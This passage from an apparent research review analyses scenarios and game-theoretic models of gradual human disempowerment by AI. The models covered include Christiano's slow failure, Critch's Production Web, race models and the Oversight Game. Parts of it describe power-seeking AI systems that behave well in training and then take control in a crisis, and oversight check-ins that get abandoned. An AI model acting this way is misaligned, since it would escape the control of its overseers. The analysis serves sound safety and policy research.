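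## Scenarios in which no single agent causes the failure

From 2019 onwards, several safety researchers described slow failures in more detail than Bostrom had, mostly in scenarios, which are short accounts of possible futures. If each step follows plausibly from the one before, a scenario can show that a disaster is conceivable without a malicious actor or a single fatal mistake. That does not establish that the disaster is likely, because the writer picks every step, and each extra detail makes the whole story less probable.

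*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) presents its scenarios as possibilities that researchers ought to prevent, not as forecasts. Christiano, who published a scenario of slow failure in 2019, thought any precise catastrophe scenario was bound to be very unlikely. His median expectation was that people would align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

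### Christiano's slow loss of control

Christiano wanted to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. His alternative starts from the difference between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning improves both kinds of work, but the measurable kind much faster.

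In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", organisations give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. A company might use profit as a proxy for its value to customers. This works at first, but eventually the best ways to raise profit are to manipulate customers and win over regulators. People notice, adjust the proxy and ban the worst abuses. Over time the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand those to AI systems too, which also pursue proxies. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. The others look prosperous, partly because looking prosperous is one of the goals the systems pursue. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

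He also described "going out with a bang". Developers keep the AI systems that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence for its own purposes will score well too, because that gets it deployed. Such systems could behave well until a war or natural disaster makes many automated systems fail at once and people cannot regain control. This half of the scenario requires systems that seek power, so it describes a takeover.

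The whimper seems to need no such system, but it is hard to explain why nobody would reverse the change. One commenter argued that the halfway state is unstable because people will use AI systems to undo the damage if those systems are still fairly well aligned, and if people can no longer undo it, they have already lost nearly all control. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would not want them to. By then, the collective system that people had built would be much more powerful than they were and could stop them. He later wrote that the problem becomes permanent mainly through power-seeking by misaligned AI, which is the mechanism behind the bang.

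*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post, questions whether the whimper scenario is likely enough to worry about. It gives three objections but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

### From one AI system to many

Critch and Krueger focus on the number of parties involved rather than on badly chosen goals. They call one person's reliance on one AI system "single/single delegation", and argue that it will not last. Once somebody builds a powerful system, outsiders will want to share control of it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to build their own systems. Research on how one system can serve one person therefore leaves out much of what will happen as more people and systems become involved.

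In one example, research group A runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm, and A's system learns from it and gains that ability. The system is now "prepotent", meaning it changes the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. Neither group built such a system on its own. The example shows that several groups can share the blame for a catastrophe, but it isn't gradual. It is also only weakly structural, because the catastrophe would not have happened if B had kept its algorithm to itself, at least until somebody else published something similar.

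Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would coordinate in time. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for hope, because countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. But they also cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' automated trading systems caused share prices to fall sharply.

### The Production Web

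Nine months later, Critch published a much fuller story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and they include new manufacturers that can build almost anything with robots. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without outside input, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

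The safeguards fail for ordinary reasons. Banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Antitrust law doesn't stop the companies because it focuses on harm to consumers, who are enjoying plentiful cheap goods. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories for basic needs and the factories are well defended. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. Critch and Krueger had already explained why such an ending is plausible once people lose control. Machines can work under the sea and on Mars, but people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so most large changes to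 the planet would kill them.

Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, and every version ends in extinction. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, some banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. A faster version, in which software organisations trade with one another in a digital currency, reaches the point of no return in about two years.

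Critch argues that the same process, competitive pressure to produce, drives all the versions. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust, because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch thinks such processes usually have a control loop, a feedback that pushes them back on course. In the Production Web, competition provides this feedback by weeding out slower producers, whoever they are. Aligning or shutting down one company might therefore achieve little. In the restaurant example, it can even be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one walker.

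The retellings show what it would mean for the order of events not to matter, but they don't test whether it matters. If a researcher changes an input to a computer model and gets the same result, that is informative because the result could have been different. But Critch wrote all the endings himself. In the version where engineers go first, he replaces the passage in which governments fail to regulate the companies with a note that the details are the same as before. One reader who greatly admired the post still thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can survive for a long time without making the most profitable change, and customers may object to it.

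A process can be agent-agnostic and still be modeled with game theory. A game specifies positions, options and payoffs, but not who fills the positions. The two firms in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma would still reduce their checks even if their owners kept changing. Critch's examples of earlier work on such processes include the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which is a formal game.

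### Which decision goes wrong?

Christiano challenged the story in the comments under the post. He asked how shareholders could end up with nothing if every automated company does what its shareholders want. He argued that a well-aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but would spend the proceeds on its owners. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. If its automated chief executive saw a disaster coming, it could explain the danger to the board. Christiano wanted Critch to describe the decisions that such a chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting humanity.

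Critch answered that the boards give up their check-ins. At first the automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without meeting first. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to agree to stop, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

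He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the board cares about, almost nothing would be left. This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but the check-ins were meant to correct them.

Christiano did not accept that such a system was nearly aligned. He replied that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men might differ over how hard a check-in is. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and competition caused most of the harm. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training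 the system, Christiano's description fits better. This framing is helpful because a company could measure how much work its check-ins take.

They also disagreed about how much companies lose by caring about people. Suppose one owner saves and reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point. On these figures, competition works too slowly to force owners to stop spending on human needs.

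Critch thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. A subculture that puts efficiency first grows up inside one of them and makes it more productive, so the other copies the subculture's methods to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders on either side. Christiano asked why the subculture would have had an advantage. He also doubted that American and Chinese industries would cooperate at their countries' expense, because a firm that gave its methods to foreign rivals would lose money. The two did not resolve these disagreements in the thread.

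A third commenter argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China account for so much of the world economy that a handful of parties could make a deal and force companies to obey it. They would have good reason to, because they would otherwise die, and well-aligned AI advisers would tell them so. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, based on his own judgement rather than a model.

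### A failure to bargain

Critch agreed with Christiano that it is a bargaining failure when everyone ends up taking part in a system that everyone thinks is bad. He had thought this was obvious from his stories, and said he should have used the term "bargaining failure" more often in them.

In the Production Web, the competitive structure causes harm because the boards fail to reach a bargain. Their choice has the same form as the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma, except that it concerns check-ins instead of human reviewers. The example therefore undermines the simplest version of the critics' reply, that early researchers should have studied structure instead of bargaining.

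The early bargaining models don't necessarily cover this case. Nash's bargaining problem and most of Clifton's agenda start with parties who already face each other, whereas Critch's boards may never negotiate at all. There are many boards, the law discourages them from making agreements, and no single step seems serious enough to call a meeting about. Each year without check-ins also leaves the boards knowing less about their own companies and depending on them more. A model of this would have to explain why talks never start and how delay changes what the parties can still agree on. Such a model would be demanding, but everything it requires is within the scope of game theory.

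Critch's proposed remedy also comes from game theory. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of the theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested players to it. Suppose a regulator fines any firm in the Prisoner's Dilemma that cuts its checks. If the other firm keeps its checks, cutting earns 5 minus the fine, compared with 3 for keeping. If the other firm cuts, cutting earns 1 minus the fine, compared with 0. So any fine above 2 makes keeping the checks better either way. But it is hard to find a regulator who isn't also a player. In Critch's version with the automated banks, countries compete for business by loosening their rules, so the regulators face a similar dilemma.

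The closest published version of the critics' reply is Critch's complaint about the lack of overlap between the two research communities. He was complaining about who worked on the problem, not about what mathematics can represent. He thought a large and growing number of AI researchers already studied agent-agnostic processes. Many of them worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and studied how alliances form or how players exhaust a common resource. But the people who had connected such processes with human survival were mostly scholars in the humanities and social sciences. He named *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind, as one exception.

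When a reader objected that safety researchers did think about these processes, Critch agreed and said he should have asked for more communication between the groups. He also denied that he was calling for a new kind of research. His complaint therefore gives some support to a weaker historical claim that people worried about extinction made too little use of the available tools, but it doesn't support the strong modelling claim.

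### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies and governments have served people as well as they have, which the Production Web takes for granted. They think open forms of control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, matter less than the fact that institutions have always needed human labour and thought. Because of this need, institutions have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work.

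Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools. Soldiers and police officers can also check a government's power by refusing orders. Even harmful ideologies have been limited by their dependence on people, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could weaken each of these connections by doing the work, generating taxable profits, staffing the security forces and spreading ideas that no longer need human believers.

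Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments don't rely much on taxing their citizens, citizens take less part in politics, and the governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This is better evidence than a scenario, because researchers can check whether governments that depend less on taxpayers listen to them less. The comparison is imperfect, since an oil state needs human soldiers and a highly automated state might not.

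The mechanism also explains why an obvious remedy for mass job loss to AI, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could make things worse. People would have enough to eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it protects people from the economy but leaves them more exposed to the government.

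*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent causing a single defining event. In its flowchart of gradual disempowerment, AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to live. The flowchart omits the influence people lose when the state no longer needs them. An income from the state would block the path it shows, but would not restore that influence.

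Gradual disempowerment does fairly well on three of the four tests. No player has to want the end state, and nobody reverses the change, because people lose the means to resist as they lose their usefulness. Competition also drives much of the change, though the scenario takes the steady improvement of AI as given.

The theory is weakest at prediction. An illustrative chart in the paper shows wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete, so years of rising wages would not count against the theory. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws, but they don't say what level of any of these would be a warning.

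### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines gradual disempowerment and a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both scenarios include only positive feedback, which reinforces the danger, and leave out negative feedback, which would hold it back. The people in them do little to resist as their society moves towards disaster.

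Workers threatened by AI would probably fight back, as earlier workers did against machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for protection against AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy would change how AI spreads. Within a country, people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out to it might form separate political blocs.

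His term "social singularity" refers to an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. A prediction that AI will disempower people could then prove false because it leads them to resist.

Jedlička is right that these scenarios say little about organised conflict, but he overstates his case in saying that they contain only positive feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the hope that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check, and give reasons why each check might fail. They also consider protest, but argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. Christiano's scenario includes populist movements and countries that slow down. In one version of Critch's story, citizens ask their governments to close the production web, but the governments find that they can't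 do so without a civil war. These stories include resistance, but it fails because their writers chose that outcome.

Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt breaks out.

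The disagreement is therefore about which feedback is stronger. A small evolutionary game can include both. Let x be the share of firms that have handed control to AI. Suppose handing over control earns a firm an extra a, but strikes, boycotts and new regulations reduce this advantage by bx, because the backlash grows as automation spreads. Under the replicator rule, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(a − bx). If b is twice as large as a, the handover stops when half the firms have made it. If b is smaller than a, it continues until nearly all of them have.

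In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues argue that b will shrink as strikes and protests lose their force. If b fell from 2a to 1.25a, the stopping point would move from 50% to 80% of firms, and if it fell to a, the backlash would no longer stop the handover. Jedlička argues that b could instead rise suddenly once enough people feel threatened. Neither paper estimates the size of the competitive advantage or the backlash.

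## Game models of competition that wears down oversight

Anyone who builds a game has to specify the strength of competition in the payoffs, while a scenario can leave it vague. Researchers have built such games about AI safety since at least 2013. The players usually calculate correctly and all want to avoid a disaster, yet they are often less cautious than would be best for everyone.

### Racing to the Precipice

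*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%, however careful the losing teams were.

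A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because disaster is now more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity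 rises. If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived for three levels of information.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
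| **Two teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races are safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the teams' enmity, e, because at that point the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risks. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, for example, the winner's safety level is only 0.2.

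More teams don't always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, published the model in October 2013, before Barasz and colleagues' paper on cooperation by proof and several years before Clifton's agenda. Shulman, one of the model's authors, had worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and had already written about AI arms races (Shulman and Armstrong, 2011). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the 2013 model with first formalising the race to the bottom in AI development. So people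 at the centre of early AI safety research had a model that allowed any number of teams, and in one version the teams couldn't see their own capabilities. This counts against the words "few" and "mutually transparent" in the historical claim, though the teams are still coherent agents.

A defender of the claim could exclude this model because its players are human teams racing to build an AI, whereas the cooperation research is mostly about what AI systems do to one another. The distinction is fair, but it weakens the accusation that the community overlooked competition among many actors.

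The model still lacks gradual change. In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach an equilibrium. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the model skips this process and goes straight to the equilibrium. The disaster is also a single event that happens when the winner finishes its AI.

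### Why foresight does not help

Oversight usually declines gradually, and the harm may fall on many firms at once. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a choice with this structure, although its subject is jobs and consumer demand.

In the model, N identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves a firm s in costs. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so the cost of automating one more task rises at a rate k with the share already automated. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so each automated task costs the whole industry ℓ in sales. The firms split the industry's sales equally, so a firm loses only ℓ/N in sales for each task it automates.

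A firm stops automating when the saving no longer exceeds the costs the firm itself bears, which happens at an automated share of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. With s = 0.6, ℓ = 0.5 and k = 1, the results are as follows.

| | Share of tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for all firms together** | 0.10 | +0.005 |
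| **Two competing firms** | 0.35 | −0.026 |
| **Ten competing firms** | 0.55 | −0.096 |

A firm with no rivals would choose 0.10, because it would bear the whole loss. Competition makes the firms automate more, and they end up poorer than if none had automated anything.

Every firm in the model can foresee that competing to automate will leave them all worse off. Suppose ten firms have agreed to automate only 10% of their tasks, so that each gains 0.005 per task. A firm that breaks the agreement and automates 55% gains 0.106 instead, since the other nine bear most of the lost sales. If all ten automate 55%, each loses 0.096. A firm that then returns to 10% on its own loses 0.198, because it gives up most of its savings while its rivals continue to shrink the market. Automating 55% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so a better forecast of their behaviour doesn't change it.

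Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also examined possible remedies. If five of the ten firms form a coalition and maximize their joint profit, they automate 35%, while the others stay at 55%. A universal basic income, which they model as a fixed addition to demand, raises profits and living standards but leaves each firm's incentive to automate unchanged. A tax of 0.45 on each automated task brings all ten firms back to 10%, because it charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to win customers from the others by producing more, but these gains cancel out when every firm does it.

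The formula can be applied to oversight by treating the automated share as the share of human checks that a firm has removed. Then s is the saving from removing a check, and ℓ is the harm to the whole industry, such as a loss of public trust after accidents. The analogy works only if firms share the harm. A firm whose unchecked AI mostly injures its own customers bears most of the loss, so it has a good reason to keep its checks. Oversight also differs from demand because the harm may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Firms that underestimate ℓ would remove even more checks than the formula predicts.

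### The Oversight Game

A firm's decision about how much to check also depends on how its AI system and its staff work together. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this relationship with one AI system and one human. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask for help, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can correct the AI's action or shut the system down only if the AI has asked and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to find out when an AI would have an incentive to accept oversight voluntarily.

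Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, if the AI benefits from acting alone instead of asking at some step, the change cannot harm the human. The first condition is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever only one player changes strategy, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The second rules out cases in which the human benefits from being asked more often for reasons that the shared function leaves out.

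Giving the human and the AI the same reward is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the theorem unsurprising, since anything that helps one player then helps the other. Another theorem covers a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, they have a way to do so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the asking and overseeing penalties further on their own while staying safe.

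Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, not as facts about existing AI systems. They also prove weaker guarantees for cases that nearly meet them. If each player's reward at any step differs from a common reward by at most κ, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the AI's choice to act alone can lower the human's total reward by up to 400κ. Small differences between their rewards can therefore add up over a long interaction.

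In the main experiment, two copies of a language model learned to play the AI and the human in everyday tasks with risks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The player labelled "human" was also a language model and shared the AI's reward, so we can't infer from this result how a tired or hurried person would behave.

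Competition could enter this game by raising the penalty for oversight. In a smaller experiment on a grid with lava, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore later steps, a check that prevents the unsafe action is worth its 0.2-point penalty when the chance of that action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If faster rivals made delays so harmful that a check carried a 5-point penalty, this threshold would rise to 10%. The human and the AI would still agree perfectly about what to do, but they would accept risks that they would previously have checked. A designer could prevent this by making safety a fixed requirement instead of weighing it against points, but competition could also push the designer's employer to resist that requirement.

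### Stability without drift

These three models explain why a low level of oversight persists better than they explain how it comes about. None of them requires a player who wants the bad outcome. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* dislike disasters, and the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* lose money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) even though they expect to be worse off once someone succeeds.

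The models also explain why no team or firm reverses course alone. A team that restores its precautions is more likely to lose the race, and a firm that rehires its workers pays more while its rivals still reduce demand. *The AI Layoff Trap* also shows why an agreement among only some of the firms isn't enough. The Oversight Game is less relevant here, because it has no rival firms and its human never loses the ability to make corrections.

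But the race model and the layoff model are one-period games, so they can't explain drift. A modeller can make the layoff formula describe change over time by raising s, since AI keeps getting cheaper. With ten firms and the other numbers as before, raising s from 0.05 to 0.5 takes the automated share from zero to 45%, while the best share for all the firms together stays at zero. This is plausible, but the change comes from how the modeller moves s, and the firms' choices in one year don't affect their choices in the next. Evolutionary race models do generate change over time themselves.

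Oversight changes over time in the Oversight Game only because the players are learning. In the lava experiment, the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28% during training, while unsafe actions fell to zero. This decline was the opposite of harmful erosion, because the players were learning where checks were unnecessary.

The models also differ in how easily they can be tested. Nobody can measure enmity or the importance of skill well enough to test the percentages in the race model, and adding teams can either raise or lower the risk in it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas predict more clearly that profits will fall during mass layoffs and that the problem will be worst in industries with many small firms. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large enough to test this. The equivalent prediction for oversight is that firms in crowded markets will remove more checks than firms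 with few rivals. Researchers could test it by surveying firms or by tracking how AI companies change their safety commitments as competitors arrive.

### Repeated play and agreements

Game theorists' standard reply to one-period traps is that real firms meet again. Suppose the two firms from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma face the same choice every year. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each firm keeps its human reviewers until it discovers that the other has cut them, and then cuts its own forever. If a firm values each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, keeping the reviewers forever earns 3 a year and is worth 15. Cutting them secretly earns 5 a year until the other firm finds out and 1 a year afterwards. If the secret lasts three years, cheating is worth 14.8, slightly less than keeping the reviewers. If it lasts four years, cheating is worth 16.8, so the arrangement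 fails because each firm does better by cheating.

Repeated play can therefore sustain cooperation only if the firms are patient and detect defection early. The punishment must also be credible, and here the punishment is that the other firm removes its reviewers too, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

In an AI race, both firms may also suffer if either causes a disaster, which can make caution easier to sustain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a simple example with two players, each always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each on average. An unsafe player who avoids disaster earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns only 5.4 against an unsafe rival. Both players being unsafe is the only equilibrium if the chance of disaster from unsafe play is below 51.5%,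 and both being safe is the only one if it is above 92.1%. Between these values, both outcomes are stable, and the players need to trust each other enough to reach the better one, where both are safe.

Roussel and colleagues find similar regions in a model of two states that decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that fears losing control of AI enough may prefer to pause if the other does. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are near parity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but the model also has a large region in which racing is the only stable outcome.

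*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of repeated choices. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

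When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, although both firms would be better off pacing. In repeated play, a grim trigger can then sustain pacing, because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will race for good. Racing can also persist, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a brief period of safety.

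Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they release a product. A firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle region pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies could shorten it. Information about rivals helps when players can respond to it over time, as they can here. Armstrong and colleagues found such information dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut its precautions, and the team has no later chance to punish a rival for doing so.

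Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated play would let the firms in their model sustain an agreement to limit automation. With many firms, cheating is hard to detect, and firms can't observe how far their rivals have automated internally. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so a later punishment can't undo it. Agreements are easier in one respect in frontier AI development, because it involves only a few companies, but much of their work is equally hard for rivals to see.

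Under a binding rule, firms do not need to police one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of such a rule in a model of three laboratories. Without the rule, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe during this period would fall from 75% to 4.1%. If only one laboratory follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

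These figures follow from one scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of competition so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more informative. Raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only to 53.6%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit.

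Existing games therefore already include time and state variables, such as each firm's capability and the stock of safety knowledge. But their assumptions about how safety knowledge grows suit a race better than an erosion of oversight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it grows at a constant speed, and in Gan's it accumulates even when a laboratory is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety learning as given. The danger in all three is that AI outruns people's ability to control it. In a delegation cascade, that ability also shrinks as people lose practice. A modeller could represent this by making safety knowledge fall when firms cut their checks, so that each round of cuts changes the conditions for the next.

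## Bargaining and selection models of a slow loss of human leverage

Race models describe what rival developers do to one another, but people could also lose out because their terms with the AI systems that work for them get steadily worse. People have leverage over those systems as long as the systems need something from them, such as labour, chips or electricity. Bargaining theorists have studied parties with shrinking leverage since at least the 1990s, mostly to explain wars.

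### Why a growing party cannot promise restraint

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Much of Clifton's discussion of conflict draws on this article. Suppose a rising state and a declining state are bargaining over a territory that yields 1 unit a year, and each year counts 90% as much as the year before. Owning the whole territory forever is worth 10. A war would reduce the declining state's payoff by 1, whoever wins, and give the winner the whole territory forever. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, but only 30% from next year.

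Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. Fighting next year will be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the rising state will then offer terms worth only 2. Even if the rising state gives up the whole territory this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, so it attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of 45% to 55%, but nothing would force the rising state to honor it. Fearon stressed that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded.

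This happens only if power shifts quickly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50% to 30% by one percentage point a year, it would have no reason to attack in any of those twenty years.

In a slow decline, each loss can also lead to the next. Fearon's 1996 draft *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* studies states that bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. Each concession therefore weakens the state that makes it and leads to further demands. Powell explains that the two states never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power, even though the declining state could fight at the start, before it weakens.

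Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the two states start with half each, and the other numbers stay the same. Each year one state demands one percentage point of the territory, the most it can take without provoking a war. The other gives way for 40 years, until it holds a tenth. By then a war would cost it as much as it could expect to win, so its rival takes the rest. At no point would the losing state have done better by fighting. The yearly loss is proportional to the cost of war, so a state with a lower cost of war would lose territory more slowly.

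Fearon wrote this draft eight years before Tennenholtz's paper on program equilibrium. The draft uses ordinary bargaining theory, with territory as a state variable that carries each concession into the next round. Bargaining models could therefore describe gradual loss before AI safety researchers began to use them.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) lists five conditions that make it attractive for an expansionist state to take another state's territory in repeated small grabs: retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, each grab is easy, the expansionist state can calm fears about its next move, and there is more to gain. Several of these conditions could also hold when companies hand work over to AI, but there may be no expansionist power behind the handover.

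### Trade with an AI that does not care

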